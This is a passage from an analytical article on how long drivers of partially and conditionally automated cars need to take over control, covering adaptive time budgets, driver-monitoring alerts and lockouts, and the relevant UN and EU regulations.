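Gold also compared his models with a harder experiment by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, in which drivers had between 4.15 and 5.15 seconds to take over and the next lane was busy. The 80 drivers who braked took an average of 1.88 seconds to do so. Even so, 25 of the 89 participants hit the obstacle or a car in the next lane.

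The mean and standard deviation are enough to estimate how long slow takeovers last, if we assume a shape for the distribution. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a log-normal distribution is a reasonable choice. This means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. With a mean *m* of 2.54 and a standard deviation *s* of 0.82, the bell curve has

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = 0.099, so σ = 0.315

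μ = ln m − σ²/2 = 0.883

The takeover time at any percentile is then e^(μ + zσ), where z is 0 for the median, 1.645 for the 95th percentile, 2.326 for the 99th and 3.090 for the 99.9th.

Drivers also need time for the manoeuvre. A car braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* stops in the distance it would have covered in v/(2a) seconds at its original speed. For firm braking at 4 m/s² from 110 km/h, that is 3.8 seconds. The last column of the table adds this to the takeover time.

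| | Takeovers slower than this | Takeover time | Time budget needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 2.4 s | 6.2 s |
| Mean | 44% | 2.5 s | 6.4 s |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 4.1 s | 7.9 s |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 5.0 s | 8.8 s |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 6.4 s | 10.2 s |

A time budget based on the mean takeover time would be too short for 44% of takeovers. With the usual 7-second budget, about one driver in five would have to brake harder than 4 m/s² or steer around the obstacle. If a fleet issued a million takeover requests a year, 1,000 takeovers would take longer than 6.4 seconds.

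The figures at the slow end are the least certain, since 88 takeovers provide almost no direct evidence about an event that happens once in 1,000. They are probably also too low for ordinary traffic. Gold's participants were 24 years old on average, were awake, and had all practised at least one takeover. With ten vehicles per kilometre on the road, their average takeover time rose to 3.01 seconds with the same standard deviation, which puts the 99th percentile at 5.4 seconds.

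This curve does not apply to sleeping drivers, and Gold lists sleepiness among the conditions his models don't cover. If one takeover request in 1,000 reached a driver who was asleep and did not wake, the rate of missed takeovers would be at least one in 1,000, however long the time budget.

### Slow drivers and bad moments

A driver who takes six seconds to take over may usually be slow, or may be an ordinary driver who happened to be reaching for a bottle. The low intraclass correlation (0.18) in Radlmayr's experiments suggests that both cases are common.

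If drivers' baselines and the variation from one occasion to the next both follow normal distributions with the spreads Radlmayr estimated, the slowest 1% of takeovers would be about 2.3 seconds slower than expected for the situation. On average, only 0.4 seconds of that would come from the driver's baseline and 1.9 seconds from variation between occasions.

The slowest tenth of drivers would still account for about 43% of these very slow takeovers, so a carmaker that could identify slow drivers and give them more time would prevent some of the harm. But the other 57% would come from drivers not identified as slow, which is a reason to give every driver some extra time for an occasional slow takeover.

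### Drivers with no reason to hurry

Many takeovers will not involve an emergency. When a car is approaching its motorway exit, for example, the need for the driver to take over is predictable minutes in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found little research on such planned transitions, so they tested 26 drivers under no time pressure. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to resume control.

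The drivers took substantially longer to take over than drivers in earlier published experiments. Reading slowed them further and made their times vary more. A designer who adjusted for the average delay from reading but kept the same margin would therefore allow too little time for a larger share of drivers who were reading than of drivers who were monitoring.

Eriksson and Stanton object that researchers have moved away from inclusive design, which tries to accommodate the whole range of users, and now use only means or medians when designing transitions. They want carmakers and policymakers to allow for differences between drivers and variation within the same driver.

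Some drivers with long takeover times probably could have responded faster but had no urgent reason to. Their times are still a good guide to how early a car should request a takeover before an exit, because drivers will take their time there too.

### A longer budget for everyone

The simplest remedy is to give all drivers more time. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues list experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the researchers had different aims. Wan and Wu tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Yin and Pan asked older people for their preference, and the participants chose 45 seconds over 15.

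Drivers given more time respond later, which uses up about a third of the extra time in Gold's formula. The loss seems smaller over a wider range of time budgets. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which raising the budget from 3 to 15 seconds lengthened the average takeover by only about one second, from 2.07 to 3.08 seconds. Most of the added time was therefore still available for understanding the traffic and choosing a manoeuvre.

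How far ahead the car can detect a problem limits how much takeover time it can allow. At 110 km/h, a car travels 306 metres in 10 seconds and 458 metres in 15 seconds. It can use a map to anticipate a motorway exit at that distance, but its sensors may not detect a stationary lorry so far away. No system can give 10 seconds' notice of a car that swerves into the lane 2 seconds ahead.

### Earlier warnings and a car that slows down

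A car can also split the takeover request into an early signal to get ready and a later one to act. This gives drivers time to put down a laptop and look at the traffic before they have to take over. It may help slow drivers most. But some people, like the neurotic drivers in the experiment with two-stage warnings, tend to take over at the first signal.

Another way to gain time is for the car to brake while it waits for the driver. In the example of the lorry 245 metres ahead, a car travelling at 110 km/h that detects the lorry 8 seconds away can stop before reaching it by braking gently, at 1.9 m/s², even if the driver doesn't respond. Stopping on a motorway endangers the traffic behind, so this is a fallback. But it protects the slowest driver better than another two seconds of takeover time would, and it is the only measure here that protects a driver who never responds.

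As adopted in 2020, UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping systems, requires the car to begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down in its lane, if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request, but it may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself.

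These 10 seconds differ from the time budget in most experiments. In those, the simulated car usually reaches an obstacle when the budget runs out, whereas a car that meets the regulation keeps driving during the wait and then starts to slow down. According to *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), Mercedes-Benz also gave drivers 10 seconds on the road. Ten seconds would cover more than 99.9% of the takeover times in the log-normal estimate, and the fallback is meant for the rest, including the sleeping driver.

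### Predicting how long a driver will need

An adaptive time budget would vary with the driver and the situation. Liang and colleagues define it as

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre, plus a margin for comfort and prediction errors. A driver staring at a phone would get an earlier takeover request than one already watching the road.

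In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) compared 13 driver characteristics with perceived spare capacity (how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover) as predictors of takeover time. They used 479 takeovers from their simulator experiment with 57 drivers and tested each model on takeovers that they had not used to fit it.

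| Information in the model | Variation explained (R²) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics | 1% | 1.00 s |
| Perceived spare capacity | 13% | 0.94 s |
| Both | 14% | 0.94 s |

The driver characteristics were almost useless for predicting a single takeover time. Spare capacity did better, but reduced the average error by only 0.06 seconds. The researchers also grouped takeovers by spare-capacity score and averaged each group. Across these groups, spare capacity had a correlation of −0.98 with average takeover time, which is partly why they call its predictions reliable. But averaging removes nearly all the variation that a car would have to predict, so the correlation doesn't mean that a car could predict one driver's next takeover with anything like that accuracy.

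Drivers rated their spare capacity only after each takeover, so a car would also need a way to estimate it beforehand. Liang suggests using gaze and what the driver is doing, but such an estimate would add errors.

Takeover times in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.31 seconds, and the best model's predictions had a typical error of 1.21 seconds. If the errors followed a bell curve, allowing enough time for 99% of takeovers would mean adding 3.0 seconds to the overall average, or 2.8 seconds to the model's prediction. Using information about the driver would therefore reduce the margin needed to cover slow drivers by 0.2 seconds.

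Other models have higher reported accuracy. Liang and colleagues cite one by Pakdamanian's team that sorted takeover times into under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds and over 7 seconds with 93% accuracy. But the share of the longest takeovers it identified matters more for safety, because if fewer than 7% of takeovers lasted over 7 seconds, a model could miss all of them and still be 93% accurate.

Traffic density may be a better basis for adapting takeover time than the driver's character. Given the same 7 seconds to take over, Liang's participants braked harder, left smaller margins and felt more at risk in denser traffic. A car can measure traffic density with the sensors it already has, without identifying the driver.

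### The cost of underestimating

Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h predicts that the driver will need 3 seconds to take over and adds a 4-second buffer. If the driver actually needs 5 seconds, the car will be only 2 seconds from a stationary obstacle when the driver takes over, and stopping will require an emergency deceleration of 7.6 m/s². If the car instead predicts 5 seconds for a driver who needs 3, then 6 seconds remain and 2.5 m/s² is enough, but the driver has to stop reading two seconds earlier than with an accurate prediction.

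Training a prediction model to minimise its typical error gives these two mistakes equal weight. If each second too few does harm *u* and each second too many does harm *o*, the allowance that minimises expected harm is long enough to cover a fraction u/(u + o) of the takeover times the driver might have. If the two harms are equal, that allowance is the median, which is 2.4 seconds in Gold's data. If a second too few is 99 times as harmful, it is the 99th percentile, which is 5.0 seconds. An adaptive system should therefore predict how slow this takeover could plausibly be, and should allow more time when the driver's takeover time is harder to predict.

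Liang and colleagues argue that if a car allowed a slow driver too little time, the fault may lie in the car's design as well as the driver's response. They expect disputes over fault to depend heavily on the car's data recorder. An adaptive time budget would make these disputes harder to settle, because the car would have estimated moments earlier that this driver needed less time than another.

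### How large should the buffer be?

Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that earlier researchers had recommended. The remaining buffers averaged 6.0 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeovers. They also describe an experiment in which Li, Wang and colleagues tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit.

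In her thesis, Liang reports that safety and comfort were best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds and levelled off there. The experiment can't really establish this, because every driver had the same 7-second budget and so got a 5-second buffer only by taking over in 2 seconds. Longer buffers therefore came from faster takeovers, which may have gone better because the driver was more capable or the road was emptier. To find out whether slow drivers benefit from a longer buffer, researchers would have to give them more time.

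Liang also asked drivers how much more or less time they would have liked. They generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and their answers led to a simple rule: add 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. (The thesis's concluding chapter puts the switch at 2 seconds instead.)

| Predicted takeover time | Buffer | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
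| 2.0 s | 6.35 s | 8.35 s |
| 3.0 s | 6.35 s | 9.35 s |
| 3.1 s | 5.30 s | 8.40 s |
| 4.0 s | 5.30 s | 9.30 s |
| 5.0 s | 5.30 s | 10.30 s |

The rule has an awkward jump in the middle. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.1 seconds gets almost a second less in total than one with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds. Moving the threshold to 2 seconds would only move the jump. A buffer that stayed constant or grew with the predicted time would avoid it.

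The rule matched drivers' preferred time budgets with 13% less average error than a fixed 7 seconds did. But Liang derived the rule from those same drivers' preferences. Most drivers also wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed 9 seconds would have been a fairer comparison. No one has yet driven with this rule in operation, so its effect on crashes is unknown.

Liang intends adaptive budgets for planned takeovers, such as the end of a motorway section or roadworks on the route, and leaves sudden hazards to automatic fallbacks, which narrows the budgets' usefulness. If the car has minutes of notice before a limit, it can give every driver 15 or 20 seconds with little downside, and hardly needs to predict who is slow. If it has only 4 seconds, there is no extra time to give slower drivers. Adaptation can help most between these cases, when there is enough notice to vary the budget but a generous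 budget for everyone would cause many unnecessary interruptions.

### Can drivers have too much time?

The usual objection to long time budgets is that drivers will stop taking takeover requests seriously. A driver who hears an alarm, looks up and sees an empty road may decide the alarm was false and go back to watching a film. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts for this concern. They propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows up to a point and then decline.

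Some evidence suggests that the benefit of extra takeover time peaks and then declines. Liang describes an experiment by Zhang's team in which drivers preferred 7 seconds, while 9 seconds led them to pay more attention to the non-driving task. In another experiment, moderate time pressure made takeovers faster and better. But Yin and Pan's older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15, so the peak, if there is one, may come much later for some people than for others.

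The inverted U is also less worrying than it sounds. Liang and colleagues proposed the curve as a hypothesis and did not fit it to data, and their outcome measure includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety. They expect safety to stay high beyond the peak and attribute the decline mainly to a slower and more irritating takeover. Glancing back at a tablet with 9 seconds left is undesirable, but a driver who does so is still better placed than a slow driver who was given only 5 seconds.

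Carmakers can reduce the problem without shortening the time budget. They can state in the request why the driver needs to take over, for example by naming the roadworks ahead, and make the request more insistent as the limit approaches. Researchers could test whether this works by giving drivers 10 or 20 seconds to take over, over several weeks, and counting late and missed takeovers. Average takeover time would be a poor measure because drivers given 20 seconds have good reason to take longer. For now, the possibility of lower alertness is a reason to avoid requests with no visible or stated cause, but only a weak argument against allowing 10 seconds.

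### When the car gives no warning

All these options depend on the system detecting that the driver needs to take over, which it may not do under partial automation. If it fails to detect a stopped lorry, it issues no takeover request, so there is no warning time for engineers to set.

The driver's time then depends on when the lorry comes into view and when they look at it. At 110 km/h, a lorry visible from 245 metres gives an attentive driver 8 seconds. A driver who looks down at a phone just as the lorry appears and looks up 5 seconds later has 3 seconds left. Even if this driver responded in 2.4 seconds, the median for people who had just heard an alarm, the car would be 18 metres from the lorry when they braked or steered.

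An attentive driver may not have 8 seconds either. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a truck only 4 seconds away. Driving more slowly and keeping a longer gap would give the driver more time, and a carmaker can restrict its system to roads where such surprises are rarer. But under partial automation, the time a driver spends looking away reduces the time available to avoid a crash, so a longer nominal time budget can't replace watching the road.

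## Driver monitoring, warnings and lockouts for the least attentive drivers

A car can't warn the driver about a hazard it hasn't detected, so the most it can do is make sure the driver is still watching. Most cars with partial automation try to ensure this with a driver monitoring system (sensors and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive), backed by alerts and penalties. These safeguards matter most for the drivers who look away longest, and their best design depends on whether the same drivers do so on every trip.

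### Do the same drivers keep looking away?

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, grouped 89 drivers by how they divided their attention. At the researchers' request, each driver spent about 26 minutes texting and searching the internet on the central screen of a simulated car with conditional automation. For the minute before an emergency takeover, the researchers counted each driver's glances at the screen and measured the longest time they went without looking at the road. A clustering algorithm then split the drivers into three groups.

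| | Rarely looked up (20 drivers) | Middle group (36) | Often looked up (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time with eyes off the road | 44 s | 21 s | 9 s |
| Share of the minute spent looking at the road | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Average time to brake | 2.31 s | 1.86 s | 1.63 s |
| Drivers who crashed | 9 (45%) | 11 (31%) | 5 (15%) |

The drivers who rarely looked up braked latest and crashed most, although the difference in crashes across the three groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). All three groups took about the same time to put a hand on the wheel, 1.14 seconds on average. The drivers who braked latest therefore probably spent the extra time working out what was happening.

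Zeeb and colleagues found no upper limit on how long drivers would go without checking the road, although they had expected one. Glances at the screen lasted 12.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 seconds in an earlier road study of people entering addresses while driving manually.

The researchers also sorted the drivers after 11 and 19 minutes of automated driving. Between the 19th and 26th minutes, 67% of drivers stayed in the same group, and 54% were in the same group after 26 minutes as after 11. Given the sizes of the groups, chance alone would have put about 37% and 35% of drivers in the same group both times. So drivers have a lasting tendency to look up often or rarely, but a third changed group within seven minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, mileage or experience with assistance. Zeeb and colleagues suspect that personality and driving style explain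 the difference between groups, but they did not measure either.

This algorithm splits any data into as many groups as researchers ask for, so getting three groups isn't evidence that there are three kinds of driver. The drivers also did similar tasks during a single drive, which would make them look more consistent than they are from month to month.

Recordings of everyday driving cover longer periods but fewer people. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 new Autopilot users for a month. The drivers received an average of 276 attention alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381, so the alerts were spread very unevenly among them. The car locked drivers out of Autopilot 16 times. One driver accounted for 12 of these lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten had none.

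Some of this unevenness may reflect how far people drove, since those who let alerts escalate had usually driven more miles with Autopilot. With one extreme driver in a sample of 14, the true share of such drivers could be anywhere from under 1% to about a third (95% confidence interval).

Together, the two studies suggest that some drivers consistently look away more than others. A car that classified drivers on the first day would often be wrong, but one that counted each driver's alerts over several weeks might be much more accurate.

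### From the sensor to the lockout

Cars infer a driver's attention from behaviour. A torque sensor registers small turning forces on the steering wheel, a touch sensor registers contact with the rim, and a camera tracks the eyes or head. The 2020 Tesla Model 3s in Mueller's study used only torque. They had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention. A torque sensor can fail to detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and can register a nudge from a knee as a hand on the wheel.

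The car then needs a threshold, which is how long the driver may go without a sign of attention. Once the driver exceeded it, Autopilot escalated in stages:

- A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a written instruction and a flashing blue light but no sound.
- After up to about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone.
- Up to about 10 seconds later, the car sounded two tones, which quickly became continuous.
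- The car slowed down and withdrew automatic steering for the rest of the drive.

Carmakers start with an icon to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into a swerve. They add sound or vibration later because a driver looking at a phone can't see the icon. This order suits attentive drivers better, since they will notice the icon at once even if they are glancing around the cabin. A driver absorbed in a message may notice nothing until the first tone, up to 15 seconds later.

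Slowing the car protects a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed, and it gives a driver who is ignoring the alerts a physical reason to respond. Most systems steer to keep the car in its lane while slowing it, and some also call for help. A lockout is meant to stop a driver who has just misused the system from doing so again on the same trip and to discourage future attempts, so it can't help a driver who is unconscious.

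### Why one threshold suits nobody

A report for the European Commission found two limits in earlier research for a single glance away from the road, 1.6 seconds and 2 seconds. The 2-second limit is more widely accepted, because looking away for longer significantly raises the risk of a crash. An alert that simply sounded after 2 seconds would affect drivers very differently.

Suppose an attentive driver and an inattentive driver each look away from the road 400 times an hour. For the attentive driver, 2% of these looks last more than 2 seconds and 0.1% last more than 5 seconds, compared with 20% and 5% for the inattentive driver.

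| Limit | Alerts per hour, attentive driver | Alerts per hour, inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8 | 80 |
| 5 seconds | 0.4 | 20 |

The strict limit interrupts the attentive driver every seven or eight minutes, which might lead them to switch off the system or its warnings. The lenient limit hardly bothers that driver, but it misses 60 of the inattentive driver's 80 long looks.

A limit on single glances also misses drivers who keep looking back at the road just before they reach it. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 4.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second spends 90% of the time looking away, but never reaches a 5-second limit. To catch this driver, the car has to add up the time spent looking away over a longer period, such as the last half minute.

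Attentive drivers also get alerts when the sensor misjudges them. In Mueller's study, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 52% of the alerts that ended at the first stage and for which video showed their hands. Alerts came about once every four miles in the first week. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

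It isn't clear how many drivers would stop using a system because of its alerts. Mueller and colleagues cite survey results showing that many regular users found attention reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far more unpleasant. Carmakers may therefore be able to issue early reminders fairly freely, but should take more care to avoid false lockouts.

### Fourteen people learn the timing

The 14 drivers in Mueller's study (average age 39, 12 of them men) had never used partial automation. After an hour and a half of training, they used the Teslas as their own cars for a month and drove a total of 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the first and last weeks.

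| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Duration of a first-stage alert | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

Drivers learned to end an alert before it escalated, but they triggered more alerts. The alerts got shorter, yet drivers whose hands were off the wheel were no quicker to put a hand back on it. The reduction may have come from drivers who already had a hand on the wheel or who used a thumb control that also counted as a response. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off again about 1.1 seconds sooner after an alert ended.

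The researchers coded what drivers did from 10 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and the share spent on non-driving tasks rose by 9 points. Drivers spent 9 points more of the time looking down or over their shoulder but 8 points less looking at the central screen, so the time they spent looking at the road probably changed little.

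Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before the first-stage alert but only 56% during it, because they turned to the central screen to read the message. A display closer to the driver's line of sight would presumably reduce this effect.

These figures cover only the seconds around alerts, so they don't measure how much drivers looked away over whole trips. Mueller and colleagues also had no usable gaze data for about a third of the first-stage alerts.

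The number of lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. The driver with 12 lockouts also became quicker to respond. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out deter serious misuse. That is plausible, but nobody in the study drove a car without a lockout, and people may have learned how long they could ignore the alerts. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on, and two of them once tried after only two seconds, so the message may not have been clear.

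A lockout is also an imperfect sign of inattention. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the first alert began. Some of these drivers may have been watching the road and missed a silent icon. But inattention did contribute to escalation in general. Drivers spent 49% of the 10 seconds before an alert on non-driving tasks when the alert escalated, compared with 26% when it did not.

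The study can't show how much the 14 drivers differed in what they learned. The statistical models had a separate starting level for each driver but a single rate of change for everyone. An average fall in escalated alerts could therefore come from most of the drivers or from a few who had many to begin with.

### Three groups in the same Volvo

In the second study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 people in the Boston area drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the research, so Reagan and colleagues grouped the drivers by whether they took part before the updates (group A, 10 people), between them (group B, 10) or after both (group C, 9). The first update kept the lane centring on more continuously, and the second made the alerts more insistent.

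The researchers measured the share of time drivers spent on tasks that needed both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Each cell gives the share for the first two weeks, then for the last two.

| | Manual driving | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12% → 17% | 6% → 19% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
| Group B | 13% → 10% | 7% → 25% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| Group C | 15% → 19% | 32% → 34% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

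IIHS says in its summary that all three groups did distracting tasks more often with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the first two weeks, though, groups A and B did them less often with the system, as if they were still wary of it. They became more distracted later, while group C was highly distracted from the start.

Group B's figure of 25% is uncertain because, as the last column shows, it comes from only 0.6 hours (about 36 minutes) of driving by ten people. A quarter of that is nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming, so one or two long meals could account for much of the increase. Group C's result is much more reliable because it is based on about 26 hours.

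Group C's greater distraction is hard to explain because the group differed from the others in several ways. The researchers had recruited these drivers for their motorway mileage, and their training emphasised the benefits of the systems more than the other groups' training did. More insistent alerts evidently did not prevent the distraction, although they may not have caused it either.

Group C's behaviour also shows that hand monitoring can miss distraction. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers had both hands off the wheel only about 2% of the time, but spent about a third of the time on tasks that needed their eyes and at least one hand. A driver can satisfy hand detection by holding the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other, and some of the Tesla owners had learned other ways to satisfy it.

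Reagan and colleagues report results by group, so we can't tell how much individuals within a group differed. They do mention one driver in group C who steered with a leg or knee and accounted for 87% of the group's hands-free time with cruise control alone in the last two weeks. Most of this apparent group effect therefore came from one person, as with the Autopilot lockouts.

### Whose eyes can the camera read?

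A camera avoids some of the problems of hand sensing, but only if it can find the driver's eyes. Mueller's trained coders, watching recordings, could not judge gaze in 1,229 of 3,786 first-stage alerts and in 11 of the 16 lockouts, partly because of sunglasses and darkness. Cars can do better than ordinary video by using infrared light, which works in the dark and passes through many sunglasses, but not all.

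If the camera can't track the driver's eyes, the system can use head position to estimate where the driver is looking. The report for the European Commission warns that this estimate is rough and can give the wrong direction. A system that relies on head position would miss a driver who faces forward and lowers only their eyes to a phone in their lap, which is one of the most common forms of distraction.

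Cameras may also misjudge some drivers more often than others. Older people more often wear glasses, and drooping eyelids can hide part of the eye, so a camera could mistake an attentive older driver for one who is looking down. In simulator studies, older drivers tended to look away less than younger ones, so a badly designed camera might give the most alerts to some of the more attentive drivers.

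An overall accuracy figure can hide poor accuracy for some drivers. Suppose a camera judges gaze correctly 99% of the time for nine drivers in ten and 89% of the time for the tenth. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but the tenth driver experiences eleven times as many errors as each of the others. Carmakers should therefore report accuracy separately by eyewear, skin tone, eye shape and age, and report missed distraction separately from false alarms.

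### What the rules require of the car

The main international rule for partial automation is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It took effect in September 2024 and requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The next table gives the longest the car may take to respond when a driver looks away and doesn't look back.

| Time looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
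|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering at once | 397 m |
| 18 s | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop | 550 m |

A carmaker may warn sooner or skip stages. When a driver's hands leave the wheel, the first request to put them back must come after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is still looking where they should. A stronger request must follow within another 10 seconds.

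The first request would come too late for some drivers. If a stopped lorry comes into view 8 seconds ahead, a driver who has just looked down will have only 3 seconds left when the request comes. The regulation doesn't require the car to begin to stop until long after it would have hit the lorry, although any car with such a system must also have automatic emergency braking.

The UNECE regulation also addresses drivers who repeatedly look away and only glance back briefly. A glance back at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count, and the carmaker must have a strategy for these drivers, such as requiring a longer look back. The regulation leaves the details to the carmaker, so two approved cars could respond to the same driver very differently.

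The UN minimum for lockouts is lenient. It requires the carmaker to disable the system for the rest of the drive only if prolonged inattention makes the car begin more than one safe stop. Autopilot locked Mueller's drivers out after the first slowdown, whereas a car that only met the UN minimum would have let all four switch the system back on.

The section on driver monitoring also doesn't specify any ages, faces or eyewear for which the monitoring must work. The system may switch on only if it can monitor the driver. This is sensible, but people whose eyes the camera can't read could lose access to the feature altogether.

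UNECE has since relaxed its rules on hands-off driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that a committee of member countries adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation in June 2026. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, explains that the amendments allow the car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a further proposal, from April 2026, to allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

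The changes make gaze monitoring the main safeguard for hands-off drivers. ETSC objects that a person can look at the road while thinking about something else, and that no camera can detect this reliably. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that current monitoring can't directly assess mental disengagement.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces part of the discussion before the vote. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier version, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series adds uses for the technology rather than correcting safety faults, which didn't really answer the question. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring assistance too close to full automation.

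### The European distraction warning

The European Union also requires new cars, with or without partial automation, to warn distracted drivers. The requirement has applied since 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). It covered only new models at first, and *Monitoring eyes* (2023) gives 7 July 2026 as the date it extends to every new car.

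Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), a car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. Conditions that make monitoring harder can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. The zone the car must monitor lies mostly more than 30 degrees below eye level, where a driver would look at a lap or a low screen. It need not include a phone held up in front of the windscreen.

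The driver can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. This is a reasonable compromise for attentive drivers who find it irritating, but the least attentive can switch it off on every trip.

The car may also suspend this warning while driver assistance with its own suitable monitoring is active. If that monitoring only meets the minimum in UN Regulation 171, a driver who looks at their lap on a motorway could get a first warning after 3.5 seconds in manual driving but after 5 seconds with the assistance on. The UN rule covers more directions of gaze, but it is odd to allow a longer look away when the car is steering, because drivers are most tempted to look away then.

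The European Commission requires only one test driver for its spot checks of the warning. The driver's eyes must be close to a standard position, normally within 10 centimetres lengthways and 5 centimetres vertically. By default, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair, though the carmaker may choose to allow glasses or a beard. A car could therefore pass the spot check without being tested on anyone who wears glasses.

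In March 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation based on the EU rules, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. If the regulation includes the European spot check, more countries will use the same narrow test to approve cars.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, considers a much wider range of people. Since 2023 it has asked carmakers to show that driver monitoring works for people of different ages, sexes, heights, skin tones and eyelid openings, and for people who wear glasses. But its ratings are voluntary, and much of the evidence comes from the carmakers.

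### Recommendations, ratings and a recall in the United States

US crash investigators identified the problem years before most of these rules existed. Reagan and colleagues cite several federal investigations of fatal crashes in which drivers' inattention while using partial automation played a major part. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't make rules, recommended that carmakers restrict partial automation to the conditions it was designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged.

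In December 2023, after an investigation by NHTSA, which can order recalls, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. The drivers in Mueller's study used software from 2021 and 2022, so their behaviour can't show whether the update worked.

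IIHS put pressure on carmakers by rating their safeguards. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly and slow the car if the driver doesn't respond. In the first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS judged 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings assess the design of the safeguards, so even a good rating would not show that they work equally well for every face.

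### One limit, a personal limit or fewer roads?

A strict limit for everyone is the simplest remedy. The car doesn't need to identify the driver or store anything about them, so it raises few privacy concerns. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation might shorten the periods in which drivers look away, but say this still needs testing. The limit is fair in that it is the same for everyone, though drivers whom the sensors misread would get more false alarms. It would also interrupt attentive drivers because of a few inattentive ones.

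The limit could instead depend on the driver's record. Mueller and colleagues suggest that, within a trip, the car could take into account how many alerts the driver has triggered, how far they escalated, how long ago they occurred and what the driver did afterwards. A driver who picks up the phone again as soon as an alert ends would then get the next alert sooner, or get one that is loud from the start.

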